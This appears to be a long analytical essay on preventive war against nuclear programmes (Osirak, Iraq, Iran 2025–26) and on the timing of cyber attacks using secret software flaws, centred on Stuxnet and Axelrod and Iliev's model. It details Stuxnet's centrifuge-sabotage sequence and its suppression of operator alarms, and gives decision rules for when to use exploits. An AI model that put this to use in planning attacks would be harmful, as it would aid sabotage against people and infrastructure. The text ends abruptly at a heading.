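A country that wants a nuclear bomb must first obtain the material for it, either by enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It then has to build a working device and a way to deliver it. Almost all the military benefit comes once the weapons are finished. A country with half the uranium it needs is hardly safer from invasion than a country with none, but a few bombs might deter a much stronger enemy.

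Such a shift does not require a growing economy. Kocher points out in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s without alarming the United States, because neither turned its wealth into a powerful military. Iran was, if anything, falling behind the United States economically, yet a bomb would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time.

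### Arming in the open and in secret

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, which a threat of attack can deter. A nuclear programme costs money for years before it produces a weapon. If a rival can see the programme from the start and would rather fight than let it finish, a country that starts one can expect a war and no bomb, so it does better not to begin. When arming is fully visible, there should therefore be neither a programme nor a war. Some writers on AI have since proposed deterring rival projects similarly, by threatening to sabotage them.

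The result changes when a country can arm in secret. If its rival never attacked on suspicion alone, the country would build a weapon secretly and reveal it once it was finished. If the rival always attacked on suspicion, the country would not dare to arm, and the attacks would be pointless. So the country sometimes arms and the rival sometimes attacks on suspicion, which means some attacks hit countries that have no programme.

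Suppose the rival would lose 10 units by attacking and 50 if the other state built a bomb undetected. Attacking then gives the rival a smaller expected loss once it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the programme exists. If governments attacked at exactly that level of suspicion, four out of five of their targets would have no programme. If better aircraft halved the loss from attacking, the threshold would drop to 10 per cent, and nine out of ten targets would have no programme. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion in their own model, where more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming.

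### Waiting until the weapon is near

Rivals often know that a programme exists but not how far it has got. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study this situation. One state has a new weapon and would win a war now with probability *a*. Its rival has a chance λ of acquiring the weapon in any given year, which would lower the first state's chance of winning by Δ. War costs each side a fraction *c* of what is in dispute, every year from then on. Even if the rival hands over everything in dispute until it has the weapon, the first state attacks if

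a − c + [δλ/(1 − δ)](Δ − 2c) > 1.

The last bracket is the power shift minus the two sides' combined cost of war. If it is zero or less, the first state will not attack even if it knows that its rival will finish next year. If it is positive, the decision also depends on λ. Suppose the first state would win 90 per cent of the time now and 50 per cent later, and δ is again 0.95. If war costs each side 10 per cent of the stakes, the first state attacks once the rival's yearly chance of success passes about 5 per cent. If war costs each side 15 per cent, the threshold rises to about 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the first state never attacks.

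These figures assume that λ stays the same every year. In practice it starts low and rises as engineers solve problems, so the first state has a reason to delay war until the weapon is close. While it waits, the rival may finish sooner than expected. Bas and Coe think this helps to explain why Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, since his officials expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did.

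The rival also has a reason to hide its progress, because a state that never knows when the weapon is close may never feel an urgent need to attack. Statements that progress is slow are unconvincing, since any government would make them whether or not they were true. Inspections are more convincing because a country close to a weapon will want to keep inspectors out, so a country that has made little progress may need to let them in to prove it.

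Fearon's declining state feared a bad peace rather than a later attack. Bas and Coe find that fear of a later attack can also matter when either side might get the weapon first and then attack to keep the other from catching up. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes with newly acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them, which Bas and Coe interpret as partly preventive. They also think Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the 1967 war, before anyone in the region had a deliverable bomb, but acknowledge that historians dispute this.

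### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the 1970s and built it near Baghdad. Iraq described it as a research project, and international inspectors had access to the site. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, and estimated that Iraq would have its first bomb in the mid-1980s. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli bombers destroyed the reactor.

The government of Menachem Begin, by then prime minister, explained that the reactor would start operating that summer and that bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election on 30 June and doubted that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would order the attack. The reactor's start-up and the election could each have made Israel less able or less willing to attack. Both were due years before Iraq could have had a weapon, and Begin did not say that a bomb was only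 weeks away.

Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the damaged reactor in 1982, concluded that it was poorly suited to making plutonium. French technicians and the inspectors would also have had a good chance of noticing an attempt. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, found that Iraq's leaders were interested in a bomb but had not yet set up a programme to build one. Israel may well have been right that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb but wrong about how soon he could have used this reactor to build one.

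### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear bomb until 2007 to 2009, although it might build one within a year if it could buy fissile material abroad. The State Department's intelligence office doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. His government called its policy preemption, but the war was preventive, because the government feared what Iraq might be able to do later.

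Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart it had declined since then.

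Debs and Monteiro treat this war as the main example of their theory, because the United States attacked a country that was not arming but could not prove it. Saddam had a reason to leave some doubt. He told his American interrogators that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran than about the American reaction. The models include only one rival, and a government with two may find that reassuring one emboldens the other.

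David Lake, another political scientist, objected that the Bush administration was not uncertain, because everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. Kocher discusses this objection in a reply to a reader. If Lake is right, the war resulted from mistaken certainty rather than a calculated gamble. The events of March 2003 partly support him, since the inspectors supplied the best new evidence available and it did not change the American decision.

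### Iran's two windows

AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* records that Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, a short technical step from the 90 per cent suitable for weapons. Iran did this openly, and in 2022 an adviser to the supreme leader said that the country could technically make a bomb but had not decided whether to build one. Iran's rivals could therefore see most of its capability but could not be sure of its intentions.

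Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. Before the attack, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months, according to Mahoning Matters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran might have one within months or a year. But those estimates assumed that Iran would decide to build a bomb, and in March the American director of national intelligence had testified that Iran was not building one.

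Israel had two windows of opportunity to attack Iran's nuclear programme, one that would close when Iran had a bomb and another that came from Iran's temporary weakness. In the autumn of 2024, Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. It then wrecked many of Iran's long-range air defences. In December the Syrian government, another ally of Iran, fell. Israeli aircraft could now reach Iran with much less risk, but only until Iran replaced its defences.

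The second window explains the timing better. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about twelve days, yet Israel did not launch a major attack that year. By 2025, Iran's defences and allies had changed far more than the time it needed to make that material. The programme still mattered, because Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by about half between February and May 2025. The programme gave Israel a reason to attack at some point, and Iran's weakness made 2025 an attractive time.

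On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again, during negotiations, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump justified the war by claiming that Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, although his administration had said in 2025 that Iran's key nuclear sites were "obliterated", as Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) recounts. American intelligence estimated that Iran needed nine months to a year to build a bomb, longer than before the first attack. By that measure, stopping an Iranian bomb had become less urgent. Iran was also weaker, with its air defences damaged, its currency collapsing and its government facing mass protests. American officials gave other reasons for the war, including regime change.

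In 2026 the United States mainly attacked Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms factories, although Israel also hit nuclear sites. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argued that destroying air defences reduced the nuclear threat, because Iran would find it harder to protect its sites if it rushed to build a bomb. On this view, the United States could tolerate Iran's nuclear programme for longer if it kept the country too weak to defend it, which would mean attacking again whenever Iran rebuilt.

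### What remains in Iran

The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. They left about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. The IAEA thinks about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, and an analyst quoted in Arab News' *Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out* believes the rest lies under rubble at Fordow.

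Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. On 12 June 2025, it told the IAEA about a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In Bas and Coe's model, hiding progress can make an attack less likely because the other side cannot tell when time is running out, but in Debs and Monteiro's, doubt about whether a country is building a weapon leads to attacks. Eight months without inspections at the bombed sites did not prevent the attack of February 2026.

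A ceasefire began in April 2026, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. American officials said Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Both sides have a commitment problem, because Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again and the United States could withdraw the waivers. Trump had already abandoned the 2015 agreement that limited Iranian enrichment, and Iran had suffered two attacks while negotiating.

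Fighting resumed in July. The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August without one, and in November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were still possible if the United States was serious and that Iran wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks. But Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) also quotes an Iranian naval commander as saying the Strait of Hormuz remained closed.

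### Delay and backlash

Defenders of the Osirak attack argue that it denied Saddam a bomb before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier. Critics reply that the attack turned Iraq's hesitant interest in a bomb into a determined effort to build one. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq began a secret weapons programme after the bombing, based on enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. His figures are doubtful because he also made false claims about Iraq's later weapons. But after 1991 inspectors did find that Iraq's enrichment effort had been much larger than foreign governments had suspected.

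Both sides can cite the fact that Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the attack. The critics have the stronger case on how the attack affected Iraq's nuclear effort, because Iraqi scientists and the inspectors' discoveries support it. The defenders' case depends on what Osirak would have produced, and Wilson's findings suggest that it was unlikely to produce a bomb quickly. The programme continued after the 1981 attack until Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended it.

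Israel's attack on Syria is a better example of success. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. Syria is not known to have replaced it. Syria had depended on North Korean help and a single site, whereas Iraq in the 1980s had thousands of staff and several ways to enrich uranium. Syria fell into civil war a few years after the attack, so it is hard to know whether its government would otherwise have tried again.

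Before the 2025 attacks on Iran, the United States and Israel had used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges. According to American estimates, the 2025 bombing added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. The two countries attacked again eight months later. More than five weeks of bombing in 2026 did not change the estimated time, partly because the United States had concentrated on other targets and partly because the remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model, but note that such attacks may need repeating, so any one attack can be a poor guide to the total burden.

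Estimates based on uranium and machinery may miss other damage. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded in May 2026 that the attacks had badly disrupted Iran's work on the weapon itself, partly by killing the people who did it. The institute's head, David Albright, said that knowledge cannot be bombed but "know-how certainly can be destroyed", according to a news agency report republished by Mahoning Matters. But Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that Iran's capability was "largely still there", according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. Neither view is easy to verify without inspections.

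The calculation also depends on whether Iran now wants a bomb more. Ali Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies believe that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in acquiring them than he was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. However, International Business Times' *U.S. Intelligence Believed Iran's Former Supreme Leader Opposed Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that Mojtaba has never publicly endorsed a weapons programme. This evidence of backlash is weaker than that for Iraq, where scientists could later describe what happened, because it comes from unpublished assessments by a government at war with Iran.

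Delaying a nuclear programme by a few months achieves little if the attack persuades the government to start building a bomb. The estimates measure how long Iran would need after deciding to build one, so they cannot measure an attack's effect on that decision. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, an assessment by the Washington research centre CSIS, likewise calls rebuilding "ultimately a political decision".

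### Rivals that nobody bombed

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They knew a test might be close, so China did not finish unexpectedly early. In Bas and Coe's terms, the shift in power, Δ, was too small compared with the cost of war.

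Kocher notes that a country can cross the nuclear threshold only once. He therefore considers a preventive American war against China less likely, since no other Chinese military investment would bring such a sudden change. A large navy, for example, takes decades to build and is easy to see.

With North Korea, the likely casualties of a war were the larger obstacle. In 1994 the North Koreans removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from their reactor at Yongbyon, and the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the site. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a new war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped open talks. Under an agreement signed in October, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, far longer than the delay American intelligence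 attributed to the bombing of Iran. During those years it also secretly sought uranium enrichment technology. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and the United States did not attack.

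## Stuxnet and the question of when to use a secret software flaw

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges years before the 2025 bombing, got into the Natanz enrichment plant through zero-days, or secret flaws, in Windows. Anyone who holds a zero-day has to decide when to use it, because it may stop working whether or not it is used. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev offered a formula for choosing the moment in *Timing of cyber conflict*, with Stuxnet as their first example.

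### The attack on Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, metal tubes that spin at very high speed. Its control systems had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet worm had to arrive on a removable drive, perhaps one that an employee had plugged into an infected computer. The worm's four zero-days let it load itself from the drive, spread between machines that shared a printer, and take full control of them. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making Stuxnet.

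*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes one of Stuxnet's attack sequences. The worm drove the centrifuge motors towards 1,410 cycles a second for 15 minutes, close to the speed at which the rotor breaks, then returned them to normal. About 27 days later it slowed them for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the sequence began again. Throughout, it switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

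In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev give the total as 5,000, but the plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009. The figure of 5,000 matches the number that were enriching uranium that spring, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011). The worm therefore disabled about a fifth of the working centrifuges, or a ninth of all those installed.

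The evidence that Stuxnet caused the damage is strong but indirect. The normal motor speed written into its code, 1,064 cycles a second, is almost exactly that of Iran's centrifuges. These machines normally broke at a rate of up to 10 per cent a year, or about 220 in three months for a plant of that size, so 1,000 was far more than usual. Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor control that the worm targeted, and they could not rule out faulty parts.

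Axelrod and Iliev say that Stuxnet escaped detection for 17 months, but the whole operation lasted longer. An earlier version, which closed valves instead of changing motor speeds, was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant.

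### How much time it gained

Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by about six months, although they think Iran repaired the damage within two months. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 5,000 to under 4,000, then rose to about 6,000 by late 2010 or early 2011. Albright and Stricker write in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had "largely recovered" by the end of 2011.

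Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges failed. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) concludes that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka reasons that Iran began to protect its plants more carefully, which made another such attack harder, while foreign governments relaxed because they believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

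These judgements can be reconciled. A February 2011 report by Albright's institute, quoted in Dawn, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's growth but had not delayed the build-up of uranium. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Barzashka accepts that Iran might have produced even more without Stuxnet, but nobody can measure how much. Six months is a reasonable guess at the delay to the plant's expansion, but there is no good evidence that the worm delayed a bomb by six months.

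### Stakes, persistence and stealth

Axelrod and Iliev imagine the owner of a *resource*, a complete method of getting into a particular target, which may combine several exploits with an insider's help. Each year the owner sees the *stakes*, *s*, which are how much there is to gain from using the resource that year. For later years, the owner knows only the odds of different stakes.

*Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it now. *Stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does. The discount factor is *w*, which Powell calls δ. The owner picks a *threshold*, *T*, and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least *T*. *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the owner does so.

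The value of the resource, *V*, follows from the two things that can happen in a year. If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains *G*(*T*) on average and keeps a resource worth *wSV*. If they do not, the owner gains nothing this year and keeps a resource worth *wPV*. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV,

and solving for *V* gives

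V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. In the main example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival, so *S* = *P*/2. If persistence is 0.8 and the owner acts on a roll of 3 or more, the chance of acting is two in three and the average gain is 4.5. The numerator is then 3 and the denominator is 0.52, so the resource is worth 5.77. The table gives the value for other choices.

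| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | P = 0.1 | P = 0.4 | P = 0.8 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | **4.27** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.22 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 3.95 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.62 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An owner should act on any roll if the resource will probably be useless next year, but should wait for a 4 if it will certainly last until it is used.

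A simpler rule follows from the same equation. Acting now brings in *s* but lowers the chance of still having the resource next year from *P* to *S*. The owner should therefore act when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right side is the future value that the owner risks by acting. With persistence at 0.8, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or 2.08, so a roll of 2 is slightly too low and the owner needs at least a 3 to justify acting.

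The owner has more reason to wait when persistence is higher, because acting puts more at risk. Higher stealth is a reason to act early, since the owner risks little if the victim is unlikely to notice. If persistence stays at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.4 or less, 2 when it is 0.5 or 0.6, and 1 when it is 0.7 or more.

Rare, very high stakes also favour patience, since they raise *V* without making an ordinary year any more rewarding. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the numbers on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which they think is closer to international politics. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the owner should then wait for an 8 or higher. That is the fourth-lowest number, whereas the third-lowest was enough on the ordinary die. Acting every year loses the owner about 5 per cent of the resource's value with the ordinary die and 19 per cent with the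 new one. By contrast, criminals who steal credit card numbers face stakes that hardly change from year to year, so they should use an exploit at once and for as long as it works.

Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to the market in zero-days, where the best exploits sold for over $100,000. As more people search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find any given flaw, so its persistence falls. Its owner should then use it sooner and at lower stakes. AI that searches for flaws would have the same effect.

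### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet had fairly good stealth, and that its persistence was low because it depended on four zero-days at once. The stakes were high, because delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could make weapons-grade uranium. All three conditions favour using the worm as soon as possible, and Axelrod and Iliev think that is what happened.

Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth. It hit 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within days. Mistakes in the code suggest that it was written in a hurry. Axelrod and Iliev infer that the stakes must have seemed high to Iran's leaders, who wanted to show that they would respond to attacks such as Stuxnet. They also infer that China may have expected its tools to expire soon, or expected some victims not to notice, because it kept using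 them for routine industrial espionage when little was at stake.

The fourth case involves economic pressure rather than computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped selling them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and factories elsewhere. China's hold on the market had high persistence and almost no stealth, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the weapon for a larger dispute.

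These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. A test would need estimates of persistence, stealth and stakes made without looking at what the owner did. For Aramco and Chinese espionage, Axelrod and Iliev start from the decision and infer the values that would justify it. When China's restriction of rare-earth exports did not fit the model, they concluded that China had made a mistake. They may also have dismissed this resource too quickly, since China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and gained considerable leverage over the United States.

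The computer scientist Eerke Boiten made a similar complaint on a University of Kent blog soon after publication. He wrote that the model requires its user to guess some probabilities and then "measure some unmeasurables", and that the case studies never assign values to the variables. He still found the concepts useful, which seems fair, because people can often tell which of two exploits is stealthier without being able to put a number on stealth.

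### Losses and changing stakes

In the original model, using a resource can never leave its owner worse off than doing nothing. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that being discovered can harm the owner, and cite the damage to relations with Germany after the United States was accused of tapping Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev mention such harms, including the precedent Stuxnet set for industrial sabotage, but do not assign them a numerical value in their examples.

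Paulson and Griffin also find the idea of stakes too vague, since every situation seems important in a tense political climate. They reject the assumption that each year's stakes are independent of the last, like rolls of a die, because a crisis today makes a crisis tomorrow more likely. Axelrod and Iliev had accepted that this would matter over very short periods, but it matters over long ones too. Iran was getting steadily closer to a bomb, so whoever made Stuxnet could expect the value of a delay to fall, a trend that independent rolls of a die cannot represent.

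In Paulson and Griffin's version, the attacker chooses a launch date τ. A working weapon brings a gain *G* in each period, and a discovered one brings a loss *L* (a negative number). The value of launching at τ is

V(τ) = (wP)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [S^(t−τ) E[G(t)] + (1 − S^(t−τ)) E[L(t)]],

where the sum covers every period *t* after the launch, and E marks an expected value. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should launch either immediately or never. Waiting cannot improve the bargain, and meanwhile the weapon may expire.

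A small change in the guesses can determine whether the attacker should launch at once or never. For Stuxnet, Paulson and Griffin set persistence at 0.2, stealth at 0.8, the gain at 5 and the loss at 2. If these values stay constant indefinitely, launching at once is worth about 5. If the loss is 3 instead of 2, launching has negative value and the attacker should never do it. An attacker may therefore do better to let an exploit expire than to use it.

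Their other results are less reliable. They let gains rise and fall at random and found that larger swings favoured an earlier launch. But their simulation picked the best date for each run after all ten periods had played out, using knowledge no commander has. The formula is also flawed because it multiplies only the gain in the launch period by *P*^τ, the chance that the weapon survives until launch, so a weapon that has already expired can still produce gains in later periods. This probably explains an odd result in their version of the Chinese espionage case, where cutting persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 made the latest possible launch the best choice more often. The rule of launching now or never still holds if *P*^τ multiplies everything.

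### When both sides may find the same flaw

Both of these models have a single decision-maker. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) has two rivals who use the same software and may each discover the same flaw. A player who has found it can attack at once or take more time to improve the attack. The first attack reveals the flaw and ends the game.

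If both players know the flaw, both attack immediately. A player who alone knows it may wait, but only while one more period of work adds more to the value of the attack than

p₂ × a₂(1),

where p₂ is the rival's chance of finding the flaw in that period and a₂(1) is the value of the rival's first, hurried attack. Suppose the attack is worth 1 today and gains 1 each period until it reaches 5. If the rival has a one in five chance of finding the flaw and its hurried attack would be worth 1, waiting costs only 0.2 a period, and the player should wait until the attack is worth 5. If the rival's attack would be worth 6, waiting costs 1.2 and the player should attack at once.

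Schramm and colleagues conclude that slow approval procedures put a government at a disadvantage, and that beyond a certain delay even perfect skill at finding flaws cannot make up for it. They also conclude that deterrence is weak, because the first attack leaves the victim with nothing to retaliate with. This is a more extreme version of the problem of the vulnerable bombers, since a player destroys the enemy's weapon by using its own copy.

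Much of this follows from the assumptions. There is only one flaw, and each player learns at once whether the other has found it, although real governments guard that secret closely. The game is also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Unlike war in Fearon's and Powell's models, an attack destroys nothing of joint value, so the two sides have no reason to make a deal. The model can therefore show how enemies already determined to fight would race to strike first, but not whether secret flaws make enemies fight. Schramm and colleagues acknowledge that large arsenals, or a threat of military or economic retaliation, might restore some deterrence. The research company NSI (2019) built a model that includes such responses, and points out that anyone threatening to retaliate with a cyber weapon has to consider that it may work only once.

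A government that finds a flaw can also report it to the software's maker, which protects its own citizens along with its enemy's. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia studied that choice in their 2010 paper *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* In their first game, a state that alone holds a flaw gains 1 and its rival loses 1, while both states lose δ to ordinary crime for each unrepaired flaw. If the states are equally skilled, both keep their flaws secret as long as δ is below one third. Above that, one of them does better to report what it finds. An outcome in which both report is almost never stable, because a state that expects its rival to report everything can safely keep its own discoveries secret.

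In Moore and colleagues' model, states became less willing to keep a flaw secret when the other side was more likely to find it too. Axelrod and Iliev expect the same change to make owners attack sooner, but their model does not include the option of reporting the flaw. A flaw loses its value as a weapon once it becomes public, so an owner who expects that to happen soon gives up less by reporting it.

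### How long secret flaws lasted

Axelrod and Iliev had little data for their two probabilities. For stealth, they cited a finding that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before discovery. If the risk of discovery were constant, *S* would be about 0.3. For persistence, they cited a study of flaws in Chrome and Firefox, which found that only 3 to 5 per cent were independently rediscovered within three years. They concluded that *P* was close to 1 for flaws of this kind.

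*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) provides the best evidence on how long software flaws stayed secret before AI began to find them in large numbers. The RAND study examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws they used stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. RAND found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret, though it may have had too few examples to detect one.

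RAND also found that outsiders discovered and published 0.87 per cent of the flaws in the group's secret stockpile in 90 days, 5.7 per cent in a year and 40 per cent over all 14 years.

RAND's collection may not be typical. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that in his experience flaws lasted about a year on average, and three at most. At a constant risk, RAND's average life of 6.9 years gives a yearly persistence of about 0.87, while Brown's average of one year gives about 0.37. In the die example, an owner who used Brown's figure would act on any roll, and one who used RAND's would wait for a 3.

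Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to software makers. Their first version estimated that others rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). They revised the estimate three months later because some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were automatic duplicates from Google's testing software or repeat reports by the same person. The corrected rate was 12.7 per cent overall, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier study of flaws in Microsoft software had found a rate of just under 8 per cent.

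These rates are higher than RAND's partly because Herr and colleagues studied flaws that researchers had already found and reported, often for a reward. Such flaws are probably easier to find than those in a professional stockpile. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw, in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. A constant yearly rate may therefore understate how suddenly a secret flaw can become worthless.

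Neither study could count the flaws that two governments had each found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that this overlap is what most worries people who want governments to report flaws. It matters less to the owner of an exploit, because the exploit still works after a rival secretly discovers the flaw, unless the rival quietly protects its own machines. An exploit can also keep working for a time after the flaw becomes public. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that about 30 per cent of flaws remained unpatched a month after publication.

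The RAND figures cast some doubt on Axelrod and Iliev's explanation for Stuxnet. If the worm needed all four of its zero-days, and each had the average life in RAND's collection, the chance that all four would survive another year was about 56 per cent. Using RAND's yearly rediscovery rate instead gives about 79 per cent. Neither chance is low enough to force anyone to hurry, although the worm's makers could not have known these figures and may have feared worse. The makers also depended on Iran keeping the same motor controls and Siemens equipment, about which they apparently knew more than international inspectors did. Jon Lindsay takes the complexity of such an operation as a sign that cyber attacks are harder than many people assume. Iran's progress towards a bomb was probably the stronger reason to act early, because it would have reduced the value of the attack even if the flaws had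 stayed secret for another decade.

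## What attackers do when a flaw is about to be patched

Most attackers who know of a secret flaw can only guess how long they will be able to exploit it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw and starts writing a patch, the attackers face a deadline, though they may not know the date. Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that they should then attack sooner and for smaller gains. Attacks on Microsoft Exchange in 2021, SharePoint in 2025 and PHP in 2026 provide the most direct evidence on whether they do.

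A rush of attacks just before a patch can have causes other than the attackers' fear of losing the flaw. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and keep quiet until a patch is ready, an arrangement called an *embargo*. Some set a time limit, such as Google's Project Zero, which publishes a flaw if the maker has not fixed it within 90 days. As the release date approaches, the maker often tells security firms and hosting companies so that they can protect their customers. An approaching patch gives existing attackers a reason to hurry, but these early warnings also make a leak to new attackers more likely, and someone else may have found the flaw independently.

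An attacker who fears that a patch will soon make a flaw useless has probably used it already, and will now attack many more targets and care less about being noticed. If details of the flaw leak, new attackers should appear soon after outsiders learn them. Independent discovery is the best explanation for attacks that began before the maker knew about the flaw.

### Microsoft Exchange, 2021

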